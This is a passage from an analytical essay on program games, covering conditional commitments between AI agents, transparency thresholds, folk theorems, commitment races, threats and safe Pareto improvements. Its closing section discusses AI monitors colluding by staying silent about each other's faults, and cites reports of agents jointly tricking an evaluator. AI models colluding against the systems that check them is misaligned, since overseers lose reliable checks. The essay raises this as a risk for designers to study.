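*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) lists program games, after legal and smart contracts, as a possible new way to make joint commitments. This can mislead, because a program game assumes that something already binds each principal to the program's choice and does not supply that enforcement itself.

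Enforcing agreements can also make much cooperation possible without agents reading each other's code. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts in a game that combines bargaining with finding a route to a goal. Some contracts were compiled into code, while others stayed in ordinary language and needed interpretation. The agents cooperated better with contracts than through ordinary trading.

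The second premise is therefore most plausible for actions a computer can carry out by itself, such as payments. It is much less plausible for building a weapon or training a model, because a verified program may have no control over what its owner does.

### How much the parties need to know

Cooperation may not require full transparency. Critch and colleagues argue that ordinary game theory already assumes a good deal of mutual knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, each player needs some reason to expect the others to play their part. When a mediator recommends an equilibrium, for example, Alice will follow the recommendation if she expects Bob to, and vice versa, but the recommendation alone doesn't guarantee either expectation. If they talk until their expectations match, each comes to understand the other to some extent. Critch and colleagues ask why they would not use that understanding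 to reveal cooperative commitments instead.

This argument doesn't work well for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection is better there whatever the other player does, so Alice and Bob can reach the equilibrium while knowing nothing about each other. The argument is stronger for games like the Stag Hunt, where each hunter's best choice depends on what the other does. But even there, Alice may know what Bob will do without knowing how he decides, just as drivers expect each other to keep to one side of the road because of custom. To verify a conditional commitment, Alice needs to know what Bob would do if her own program were different, and custom would not tell her that. Critch and colleagues claim only that the required transparency would often be available. It is most likely to be available when the players have learned about each other through inspection.

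Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program only a belief about its opponent. Their model can be used to work out what an inspection has to reveal. A player has "undetectable deviations" if she can always replace her program with one that takes whatever action she wants and leaves her opponent's belief unchanged. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game's pure equilibria, in which nobody picks a program at random, produce exactly the outcomes of the original game's pure Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

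To see why, suppose Alice's and Bob's programs cooperate with each other. Alice replaces hers with a program that defects but looks the same to Bob's program. Bob's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so Alice gets 4 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it is under full transparency.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player can deviate without being detected. That player defects in every pure equilibrium, and the other player then does better by defecting too. So Alice could publish her system's design, its training data and thousands of test results, but these would not support cooperation if she could still secretly change what the system does in the game itself.

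The theorem covers only changes that are certain to go unnoticed, but a real inspection might catch some and miss others. Suppose Bob's program notices Alice's switch to defection with probability *d* and then defects as well. With the payoffs used here, Alice expects 4 − 3*d* from switching and 3 from cooperating, so she gains nothing by switching if *d* is at least one third. This calculation ignores false alarms, but it suggests that verification can support cooperation even when it is far from perfect.

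### An experiment with partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also calculated how the equilibria change with the level of transparency. They used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. This is the earlier game with one point subtracted from every payoff.

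They varied transparency from 0, where a program learns nothing about which opponent it faces, to 1, where it knows exactly. They also gave the programs a caution level. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it assigns at least an 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it could identify that opponent.

At this caution level, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, and a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14. At a caution level of 1, cooperation required full transparency. Less cautious programs need less information to cooperate, but they give up some protection. Unlike the original, a version of DupocBot that acts on a belief can be exploited, because it can mistake a defector for a cooperator.

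The figure of 0.48 applies only to this experiment, because the researchers picked the eight programs by hand and a principal can submit only one of those eight. Nobody can submit a ninth program that looks almost exactly like DupocBot but always defects, as a real opponent would try to do. This limitation matters most for a second set of calculations, in which programs were harder to tell apart the more similar their code was. There the threshold was even lower, 0.07 at a caution level of 0.5, yet changing a single word of DupocBot's code turns it into a program that always defects.

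The single sharp threshold also depends on an assumption about the pairings, which remains undecided because the question about proof length is open. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not through a single threshold.

### Seeing only how similar the other player is

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues reduce the information much further. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player submits a policy whose only input is one number, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. They prove that this can be enough for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

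For example, suppose each principal chooses a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If Alice and Bob both choose 1, there is no gap, so both policies always cooperate and each principal gets 3.

If Alice lowers her threshold to 0.9, the gap is 0.1. Her policy then defects 20% of the time, which gains her 0.2 points on average. But Bob's policy defects 10% of the time, which loses her 0.3 points, so she ends up with 2.9. Larger reductions lower her score further. Raising her threshold doesn't help either, because Bob's policy then defects some of the time while hers still always cooperates.

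This works because Alice cannot change how her policy behaves without also changing the number that Bob's policy receives. Finding such an equilibrium is harder than proving that it exists. Randomly initialized policies that repeatedly learned the best response to each other generally ended in mutual defection, but policies with suitable pretraining reached partly cooperative equilibria.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) applies the idea to language models, using benchmark results to calculate how similar two models are. It finds that telling models about their similarity can lead them to cooperate. However, a model's benchmark results are already fixed when it makes its choice, so defecting would not change the score that the other model sees. Its only reason to cooperate would be that a similar model will probably choose as it does, which is the disputed argument about copies. Two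 models with nearly identical benchmark results could also act differently when one of them could gain by defecting.

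## Bargaining, threats and collusion among agents that can commit

The fourth premise is that if Alice's and Bob's AI systems can read and verify each other's programs, Alice and Bob will settle on a good equilibrium. This is hard to guarantee because program games have so many equilibria.

### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz showed that programs that can compare their texts can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least the most it could get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Each program plays its part in the chosen outcome if the other program's text matches the expected text, and otherwise punishes the other player. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result for repeated games that was common knowledge before anyone published it.

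In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the guaranteed minimum is 1, because Bob can hold Alice to 1 by defecting. Suppose Alice's program always cooperates with Bob's, while his cooperates with hers only 40% of the time. Alice averages 1.2 and Bob averages 3.6. If either principal submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the one who switched gets at most 1. The original pair of programs is therefore an equilibrium, although Bob gets three times as much as Alice.

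Other games have even worse equilibria. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, uses these payoffs:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Go straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

A driver can always get at least 0 by swerving. Suppose each program goes straight 65% of the time against the expected program, and all of the time against any other. The drivers crash about 42% of the time and average 0.1 points each. Neither principal gains by switching programs, because the other program would then always go straight, and the best reply to that earns 0. In every equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, at least one driver averages more than 0.1.

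The principals may also aim for different equilibria. If Bob submits the program for the lopsided outcome and Alice submits the exact-copy program, neither program finds the text it checks for, so both defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may pick an equilibrium slightly better for itself, and the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

Giving the programs less information can narrow the choice of equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that when programs see only how similar they are, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Among other conditions, the theorem requires that the players' positions be interchangeable and that each action add a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here meets both conditions, but Chicken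 fails the second. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that players will reach the best equilibrium, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

### Whether learning or evolution finds cooperation

Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection. By contrast, in simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, every starting population of eight programs ended in full cooperation.

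In Hutter's experiments, two learners repeatedly played the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and adjusted their policies after each round. A policy sets how often a learner predicts its opponent's move before acting, and how often it cooperates when it predicts cooperation, predicts defection, or makes no prediction. The ε-grounded FairBot is one such policy. Learners that simply moved towards higher payoffs ended up always defecting.

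Even when the learners started close to the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperation began to break down after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that nearly always reciprocates, a learner does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, since this avoids accidental retaliation. But once the learner stops responding to what its opponent does, the opponent has no reason to keep cooperating.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes another obstacle, which explains why its policies needed pretraining to reach even partial cooperation. Cooperating only with similar opponents helps only if the opponent already does the same. Otherwise defection is a best reply, so training doesn't move a randomly initialised learner towards conditional cooperation. The pretraining rewarded policies for doing well against copies of themselves and against random opponents.

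Duclaux and colleagues began with finished programs, including DupocBot. In their simulations, a program's share of the population grows whenever it earns more than the average. All 1,000 random starting mixtures reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. DupocBot spreads easily among defectors. In these simulations, it gets 0 against an unconditional defector, just as another defector would, but two DupocBots get 2 each, so even a few of them earn more than the defectors around them.

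The result depends somewhat on which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, one of which cooperates with unconditional defectors but defects against DupocBot. The share of populations that reached full cooperation then fell to 97.5%, and 23 of the 1,000 were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

These findings are compatible because selection can spread a conditional cooperator that someone has already written, but simple learning is bad at inventing one. Hutter found that learners did much better when they took into account how their changes would affect the opponent's learning. At the best setting, two such learners almost always ended up cooperating. Designers could also supply a conditional cooperator themselves. But these encouraging results all come from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to aim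 for.

### When commitment backfires

In Chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve, and Hutter's more sophisticated learners tried to make their opponents do so. Some learned to go straight whatever the opponent did, which made swerving the opponent's best response. The traditional example of this strategy is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver.

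A principal would want the learner that does this best. But with one of the two learning methods Hutter tested, two copies of the most successful learner averaged about 21 points each, when each could have had 30 if both had swerved. In some versions, each learner expected that going straight would force the other to swerve, so both could end up going straight.

Reading each other's code doesn't solve this problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting in one of three possible slots. Each principal gets 3 points from their favourite slot, 1 from either of the others, and nothing if there is no meeting.

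Suppose each principal expects the other's program to ask for its favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists on a different one. Each principal then does best to submit a program that always insists on the slot that principal prefers. If both do so, there is no meeting, even though each program could read the other's code, because neither principal wrote a program that would respond to what it read.

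Timing makes this worse. If Alice can visibly commit to a demand before Bob chooses his program, Bob does best to give in. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before thinking through what the other might do. Daniel Kokotajlo named this *The Commitment Races problem* in a 2019 essay. Both sides could bind themselves to incompatible demands before either learns of the other's. The standard program game doesn't include this race because both principals submit their programs at the same time.

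The technology that makes conditional promises credible also makes threats credible. In the lopsided equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob's program is effectively an ultimatum. It always defects unless Alice submits the program that always cooperates with his, and even then it cooperates only 40% of the time. If Alice learns that Bob can no longer change his program, she gets 1.2 by giving in and at most 1 by refusing. If she had committed first to DupocBot's conditional offer, Bob's best reply would have been to cooperate.

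Dafoe and colleagues accept that research on cooperation may also improve coercive capabilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats, extortion, and rigid or mistaken commitments among the risks related to commitment. Its suggested research directions include mutual transparency, limits on the power to commit, and keeping humans in the loop. But keeping humans in the loop can make promises less credible, because a person who can cancel a mistaken threat can usually cancel a promise as well.

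Transparency is more clearly helpful when secrets cause the conflict. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could avert a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong. But the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack. The first country therefore refuses inspection, and war follows.

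A program could instead reveal the information only to a program that has committed not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each side at least its guaranteed minimum. An outcome is efficient if no alternative makes one side better off without making another worse off. This is another folk theorem, so the countries still have to settle on one of those outcomes.

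### Making conflict less costly

Parties that can't be sure of agreeing can at least try to make disagreement less harmful. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) proposes that principals do this by changing their delegates' instructions. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how delegates play that leaves every principal at least as well off as in the original game, however the delegates would have played it.

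For example, suppose two parties' delegates would go to war over territory. The parties could instead tell the delegates to hold a lottery that gives each party the same chance of winning the territory as the war would, so that both avoid the damage of fighting.

The principals don't need to predict how their delegates will bargain, but the proposal assumes that delegates never choose an option when another is better no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The principals can therefore give their delegates artificial payoffs that make the milder conflict count as heavily as the war would have, so that the delegates bargain just as they would have under the threat of war.

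DiGiovanni and colleagues consider principals who do have beliefs about what the other side will submit, and they build the improvement into the programs. Suppose Alice's and Bob's programs must divide 100, and each can demand 40 or 60. If the demands add up to more than 100, the two sides fight and each gets 10. Both principals have a default program that demands 60. Alice turns hers into a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

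1. It checks whether Bob's program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs Alice's default program.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other. Here, both would demand 60, and they would fight.
3. It looks up Alice's replacement for that outcome, which must leave neither side worse off, and compares it with Bob's. Suppose both replacements are a settlement that leaves each side with 30.
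4. If the replacements match, it carries out Alice's part of the settlement. Otherwise, it goes ahead with the fight.

If Bob's program follows the same steps, each principal gets 30 instead of 10. If Bob submits an ordinary program, Alice's default program runs as it would have anyway. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal who is certain that other programs won't punish renegotiation never expects to lose by adding it.

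However, agents may demand more when conflict is milder. Suppose Alice expects Bob to demand 60 with probability *p* and 40 otherwise. If she demands 40, she gets 40 for certain. If she demands 60, she expects 60 − 50*p* if disagreement leads to a fight and 60 − 30*p* if it leads to the settlement. A fight would deter her from demanding 60 once *p* is above 0.4, but the settlement would deter her only once *p* is above two thirds.

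Oesterheld and Conitzer's proposal avoids this problem because the delegates bargain as if the milder conflict were as bad as the original. DiGiovanni and colleagues rely on their assumption that other programs treat a renegotiation program exactly as they would treat its default. They think it implausible that anyone would single out renegotiation for punishment. That answers the worry that Alice would lose bargaining power by being willing to settle. But the proof takes each principal's beliefs about the other as given, so it doesn't show that demands would stay the same once everyone knew that settlements were available.

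The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. If Alice wants to replace the fight with 45 for herself and 25 for Bob, and Bob wants the reverse, the replacements don't match and the fight goes ahead. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable settlements, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one settlement from the overlap.

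With further assumptions about beliefs, they prove that principals will accept enough settlements to guarantee each side a floor, which is the least that side gets in any efficient outcome. In the example, the efficient outcomes are 60–40 and 40–60, so each side's floor is 40, up from 30 in the original settlement. Alice can safely accept settlements that give Bob 40 and herself at least 40, because Bob gets 40 even in her favourite outcome. If she also accepted 50–50, Bob could hold out for it, and she might lose her chance of getting 60.

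This guarantee ensures that each party gets at least what it would get in its worst efficient outcome. If the programs could demand everything, the efficient outcomes would include 100–0 and 0–100, so each party would be guaranteed zero, which is no better than the fight. The guarantee is most useful when the parties disagree about which of a few reasonable deals to choose. Each program must also be able to recognise the other as a renegotiation program, so the designers need to agree on a common template in advance.

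### When cooperation harms other people

The fifth premise is that cooperation among AI systems is good for everyone else it affects. Hammond and colleagues call cooperation "collusion" in settings where people want the agents to compete, such as markets. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that some approaches to AI safety also rely on competition between AI systems.

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with this kind of collusion. If two AI systems are supposed to report each other's faults, each may do better by reporting, though both would prefer that neither did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperate" means staying silent. The same theorems apply, so whatever makes cooperation robust also makes collusion robust. Duclaux and colleagues found that every population in their simulations reached full cooperation once transparency was high enough, and they conclude that designers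 should pay attention to how much such systems can learn about each other.

Duclaux and colleagues also mention 2026 reports of AI agents working together to trick an evaluator, in some cases ending their own runs to obtain information for others. They do not claim that those agents read each other's code, and the programs in their simulations are far simpler than the AI models in the reports. Still, the risk of such collusion makes openness harder to judge, because if a developer publishes a system's code so that outsiders can check it, the system's rivals and the AI systems meant to monitor it can read that code too.

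Dafoe and colleagues recognise that cooperation can harm people who are left out of it, but hypothesise that broad improvements in cooperative ability are beneficial. They argue that gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when both players in a chess match train harder, whereas gains in cooperative ability add up. They extend this argument to destructive abilities, citing the restraint that nuclear-armed states have shown towards each other. They also argue that agents have an interest in helping others become better cooperators.

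This argument depends heavily on the word "broad". The customers of two colluding firms don't submit programs, so they gain nothing from the firms' ability to make conditional commitments. Coercive gains cancel out only if the parties acquire them at a similar pace, and deterrence fails if someone carries out a threat by mistake. The argument is weakest for AI systems meant to check one another. People rely on those systems not to cooperate, so making all of them better at cooperation could make the checks less reliable.
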